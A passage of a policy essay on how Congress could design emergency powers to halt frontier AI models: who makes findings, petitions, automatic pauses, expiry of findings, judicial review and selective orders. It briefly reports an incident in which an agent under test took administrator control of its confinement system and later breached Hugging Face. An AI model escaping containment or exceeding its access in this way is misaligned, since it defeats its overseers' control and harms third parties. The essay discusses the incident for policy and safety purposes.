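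The remaining objection is that the government should wait until the evidence is better. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". If officials act early, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, and if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave the public unprotected when the danger arrives. OpenAI's staff decided to wait on 27 June, and Hugging Face suffered the consequences. One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

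In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof is not neutral when the industry controls much of the evidence. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to register models, report incidents and allow outside scrutiny.

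This is a stronger argument for information orders than for shutdowns. Someone can accept that companies hold the evidence and still doubt that an official should halt a model before seeing that evidence. In the Hugging Face case, requiring information might have been enough. If companies had been required to report within 24 hours any takeover of internal systems by an agent, the Secretary would have received a report by the evening of 6 July, before OpenAI restarted its tests and more than four days before the first breach.

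## Who makes the finding, who can force it and who can undo it

A report to the government on 6 July would have helped only if the Secretary who received it had been willing to act. Both July 2026 bills give the emergency power to a cabinet member, and neither requires that person to use it. The White House spent the autumn arguing against AI regulation, so Congress has to plan for a Secretary who would rather not act.

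### A secretary, a commission or a panel

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security before making a finding, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The President chooses the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, so this adviser would be unusually dependent on the Secretary.

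A single official can decide overnight, and voters know whom to blame. But a cabinet secretary has other duties, and the Commerce Secretary's include promoting American industry. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that when Howard Lutnick lifted the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, he said his department had worked with the company partly to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a bill from Sen. Sanders would create a separate, cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its head would not have to promote exports but could still be dismissed by the President.

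Congress used to deal with this problem by creating independent commissions. Their members served fixed terms, and the President could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that option on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the President may remove at will the officers who exercise executive power under him, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the FTC. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. An AI regulator that could halt a model would do much the same work, so Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal either.

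The Court left a little room for exceptions. It did not define the outer limits of executive power, and it dealt with the Federal Reserve separately, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out. On the Federal Reserve, the justices ruled that the administration had failed to let an official argue her case when the President fired her, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). But the Court ties any exception for the Federal Reserve to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI regulator has no such predecessor. A commission might still be worth having, because several people would have to vote and dissenters could publish their reasons. It would also be slower, and the President could replace members whose votes he disliked.

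A panel of scientists would understand the evidence best, but experts in machine learning have no special authority on how many false alarms to accept for each emergency averted, which is a question of values. A panel that issued orders would exercise executive power, so the President could remove its members. A panel that only reported on evidence might escape this rule, since the Court accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but even that is uncertain if the scientists are government employees. The ABA Journal reports that Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, found the opinion's language "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil-service protections, though other precedents support those protections.

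Dividing the work between the Secretary and a panel of outside experts would probably be best. The panel would estimate how likely the harm was and how large it could be, and send the Secretary a short report within days. She would then decide, but would have to explain in writing any departure from the panel's estimates. The EPA divided the work in roughly this way for the greenhouse-gas finding. Congress would need to exempt the panel's emergency meetings from the rule that outside advisers must meet in public. It should keep the rule requiring balanced membership, which the Energy Department's Climate Working Group violated.

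### An administration that prefers not to regulate

Expert advice makes little difference if the Secretary has already decided against regulation. On 12 September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that Congress could not rush AI legislation. On 14 September, President Trump responded to the company heads that strong regulation would drive the industry "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reported.

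On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the accord was voluntary and seems to carry no legal force, and that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI companies, consumers and others, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton said the force would have 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report should arrive around the start of February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that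 the force's charter also requires it to review how the government learns of AI breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under existing law.

That review could help close the reporting gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. But nobody has announced that the Force can order a halt, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator.

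Clayton gave a reason for caution about regulation when he said, "The risk of not being first is high" (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). He argued that a country in the lead can better deal with the risks its adversaries create.

If he is right, a mistaken halt would do harm beyond lost sales, and the Secretary should want stronger evidence before ordering one. With the earlier figures of $1 billion for a mistaken halt and $100 billion of harm averted, the break-even probability was about 1 per cent. If she thinks a mistaken halt would also do $9 billion of damage to the American lead, the break-even probability rises to 10/110, or about 9 per cent. She could then ignore a 5 per cent chance of disaster without disputing any of the science.

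Congress could tell the official making the finding to leave competition out of it and consider competition only when choosing the remedy. The Clean Air Act treats the cost of vehicle standards the same way. The official might still choose a weak remedy, but would have to say publicly that the danger existed.

In June the administration took two of Anthropic's models offline, so it seems to object to binding rules more than to using power when it chooses. A statute that let the Secretary act but did not require her to would suit that preference, because she could halt one company's model and ignore a similar danger at another.

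### Forcing an answer

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act says that the Secretary "may" issue an order, so she would not have to. She would not have to reply to a verifier's referral either. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, who would have to review reports from companies but not those from the public.

Suing the Secretary for doing nothing would be hard. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court has presumed that judges may not review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, unless Congress has given them a standard to apply.

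Congress could create a right to petition for a finding, with a deadline for the response. The Secretary might have ten days to make the finding, reject it, or explain why the evidence does not allow a judgment. The Supreme Court left the EPA the same three options in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

Silence should count as a refusal, so that petitioners could sue on the eleventh day. The Secretary would probably lose, because he or she would have given no reasons for a judge to uphold. Congress should also say who may petition. State governments, verifiers and companies that a dangerous model might harm are sensible candidates, although the Constitution would still require them to show an injury before they could sue.

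A determined Secretary could answer every petition with a competent refusal that would survive lenient review. Petitions are also slow. If someone had filed one on 6 July 2026, the ten days would have ended on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the breach.

For faster dangers, Congress could require the company to stop whenever a listed event occurs. If the list had included an agent taking administrator control of a system meant to confine it, OpenAI would have had to stop its ExploitGym test on 5 July. The test could have resumed only if the Secretary signed a statement of her reasons for allowing it, so any reluctance to sign would have kept it stopped.

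An automatic rule leaves no room for judgment. If network scanning had been on the rule's list, OpenAI would have had to stop on 27 June over fairly normal behaviour. A list that Congress writes in 2027 will also miss dangers nobody has thought of yet. Heavy consequences may discourage people from establishing the facts, as seems to have happened when listing a hazardous air pollutant obliged the EPA to regulate it. A company could likewise monitor its agents less closely.

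These are good reasons to limit the automatic step to something small, such as pausing the affected run for three days and preserving the logs. Anything larger should require a finding by a person.

Someone must also enforce the pause. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the U.S. Attorney General, who also answers to the President, could sue a company for defying an emergency order. State attorneys general who joined the bill's reporting system could sue over late incident reports, and Congress could let them enforce automatic pauses as well. Because some of them would have political ambitions, Congress should limit their suits to the short pause and to the federal court in Washington.

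### Findings that lapse and findings that last

A later official may want to undo a finding, as the EPA did with its greenhouse gas finding in 2026. Congress can make this easier or harder, and its options differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Design | If officials do nothing | How the finding ends early | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | It lapses | The Secretary withdraws it | The danger outlasts the finding |
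| Renewal on fresh evidence | It lapses | The Secretary withdraws it | Staff must keep proving a danger that has not changed |
| Higher bar for withdrawal | It stays | The Secretary shows that the danger has gone | A mistaken finding survives because nobody can prove a negative |
| Finding written by Congress | It stays | Congress amends the law | The finding outlives the technology |

Under the FRONTIER Act, final orders lapse after 90 days but can be renewed. Keeping a model off the market for a year would therefore take four findings, even if the provisional order ran for its full 45 days. That is reasonable for an order against one model, because the company may fix the fault in a week.

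A 90-day expiry works less well for a general danger. Suppose the Secretary finds that any model with a certain capability could help an untrained person make a virus. That will probably still be true after 90 days, but a reluctant successor could let the finding lapse without giving a reason. Congress could require a written explanation for letting a finding lapse, and let petitioners challenge it.

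A higher bar for withdrawing a finding would offer more protection, but it needs careful wording. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency that changes its policy must give a more detailed justification if its new factual findings contradict the old ones. The EPA avoided most of that burden in 2026 by claiming it never had the power to make the greenhouse-gas finding. A rule requiring the agency to disprove the danger might not have stopped it. Congress could also bar the agency from withdrawing a finding on the ground that it lacked the power to make it, until a court agrees.

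A rule that makes a finding hard to undo also makes a mistaken finding hard to correct. A regulator might find a model dangerous because its agents attacked other systems during a test, and learn a year later that they almost never do so under normal instructions. If the law required proof that the model was safe before the finding could be withdrawn, the finding could stand even though the evidence no longer supported it. A better rule would require equally strong evidence for making a finding and for withdrawing it. To withdraw one, the Secretary would have to point to evidence about the danger, and a change of policy or a new reading of the law would not be enough.

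Congress can also write the finding itself, as it did in 1990 when it listed 189 hazardous air pollutants. No Secretary could then repeal it, and judges would not check it against an agency's record. But correcting it would take another Act of Congress, and AI changes faster than the hazards of a chemical do. Congress could reduce the problem by declaring a type of capability dangerous and leaving the Secretary to decide which models have it. A company could petition to have its model removed. A reluctant Secretary might find that no model qualified, so the law would also have to allow petitions to add models.

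Such a finding has recently become harder to word. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and told officials to propose a federal definition of the term, Eastern Eye reports. If Congress passed Sanders's proposed ban on "superintelligence" without defining the word, a company could dispute whether the ban covered everything the government calls by that name. A statutory definition based on what a system can do would avoid this.

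### Naming AI, the harms and the remedy

A company that loses money from an order will probably ask a judge whether Congress authorised the order. After *Loper Bright*, the Secretary could not count on judges to defer to her reading of the statute, and they could easily treat taking a leading AI model off the market as a major question.

General statutes are a risky basis for a halt. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) lists the Defense Production Act, export rules and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising existing laws for overseeing AI. Congress wrote these laws for other problems, such as military supplies and foreign threats. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the President took control of AI releases in June "without any explicit statutory authority". Lutnick lifted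 the controls within three weeks, which left that argument untested.

An AI statute should name the activities it covers, including training and internal use. It should also name the harms, since the EPA now argues that "air pollution" does not include pollution that harms people by warming the planet. An AI company could similarly argue that "safety" does not include a gradual loss of human control over computer systems.

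The statute also needs to spell out the remedy. The EPA lost *West Virginia v. EPA* because of the method it chose for cutting emissions, and a power to "restrict" a model might likewise not cover stopping its training unless the statute says so.

Clear statutory text also helps protect a finding from later administrations. In The Volokh Conspiracy, Jonathan Adler's main objection to the EPA's repeal of its endangerment finding depends on the Supreme Court having found the text clear in 2007.

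A precise list leaves some harms out. Congress could end the list with "or any harm of similar gravity", but judges often read such phrases as covering only things that resemble the rest of the list. Including varied examples and stating that the list is not complete would help.

If Congress passes both July bills, it should also make them refer to each other. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises a restriction on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly mentions section 8. A company under a Kill Switch Act order could otherwise argue that the order was unenforceable.

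The Constitution sets further limits. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines proposals to license AI models and to classify AI research. It concludes that the First Amendment's protection of free speech may partly cover a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. The paper does not focus on emergency halts, but its conclusion suggests that a halt based on what a model can do would be much easier for the Secretary to defend in court than one based on the model's political opinions. Congress could forbid the Secretary to consider the views a model expresses.

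### Secret evidence and a judge with a week

In a week, a judge can check whether the Secretary made a written finding and whether the logs support it, and she can ask why a narrower order would not have worked. Arbitrary-and-capricious review requires roughly these steps, so the main obstacle is access to the evidence rather than the lack of time to repeat months of model testing.

In June there was little record to check. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026), an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, reports that the government presented its evidence verbally. Public accounts conflicted over whether Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or had never received proof of a harmful one. Congress should require the Secretary to write down her evidence and reasons on the day she signs an order.

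The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to show the company "all information" behind a provisional order, with no exception for classified material. This favors the company, but a Secretary whose best evidence came from a spy might leave that evidence out or not act at all.

Congress could instead let a judge read the secret evidence in private and let lawyers with security clearances argue about it for the company. Judges may still dislike relying on it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court relied only on the public record, although the government had filed classified evidence, and ruled one week after hearing argument. The case shows judges can move quickly when they have to, but the justices were reviewing an Act of Congress and the parties had been preparing for months.

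Proprietary evidence is easier to handle if it belongs to the company under the order, because that company has already seen it. If it comes from a competitor, the judge can let only outside lawyers and experts see it, on the condition that they promise not to pass it on.

The FRONTIER Act requires the district court to set a schedule within 10 days of a lawsuit, but sets no deadline for a decision. It also bars most challenges to provisional orders. The bill could instead let a judge look at the sealed record in the first week and suspend any order that had no real evidence behind it, with a full review later. The judge would sometimes suspend an order that was right, so Congress should tell her to consider the harm that might occur while the order is suspended.

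### Selective orders and interested informants

The June episode also shows how a government could misuse an emergency power, or at least appear to. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had earlier flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and that the company never learned the reason for the export controls. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account that the government acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models.

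None of this proves bad faith. Amazon may simply have found a weakness and reported it. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request. The public cannot judge whether that difference was fair.

Publishing the reasons would help most. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to publish final orders, but not provisional ones. The June controls lasted less than three weeks, so a provisional order of that length could begin and end without the public seeing any reasons. Congress could require the Secretary to publish a redacted version when she sends the order to the congressional committees.

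The Secretary should also explain in her reasons why one company's model is more dangerous than its rivals'. Anthropic claimed that other public models had similar weaknesses. Maldonado would therefore require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that the capability is not already available in foreign or openly downloadable systems. She is right that a restriction does little good if users can switch to an equally dangerous model. But her test has the same flaw as the EPA's futility argument, because if several models were equally dangerous, the government could not restrict any of them. Requiring the Secretary to treat similar models alike or explain any difference would be enough.

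The government can also use an order as a bargaining tool. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to a letter from Lutnick described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The agreement therefore covered future models, which had not caused the alarm. Under the FRONTIER Act, each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met them. Congress could also require every condition to relate to the danger stated in the order.

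Requiring orders to be proportionate would limit the damage from a mistaken or malicious one. Maldonado proposes that the government tell the company about a weakness in confidence, give it a fixed time to fix the problem, and escalate only if that fails. She points out that a narrower remedy was clearly possible in June, because Mythos 5 came back first to about 100 vetted American institutions. But that arrangement let the government choose a company's customers, which OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he dislikes. Blocking one dangerous use for everybody gives officials less room for favouritism.

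The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at the department's hearing but leaves it with the company in court. A Secretary acting on a rival's tip should have to confirm the tip independently before any order lasts longer than a few days.

The FRONTIER Act takes confidential reports from the public, including a company's competitors, who could abuse the process. Congress could require competitors who file reports to disclose their commercial interest, and let the target and the judge know who filed them. Employees who report their own company should stay anonymous, since they have more to lose.

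Maldonado warns that companies may also stop volunteering information about their own weaknesses if the government responds with a recall. Congress could promise a company that reports a flaw in its own model a chance to fix it before the government issues any wider order, unless the delay would endanger people.
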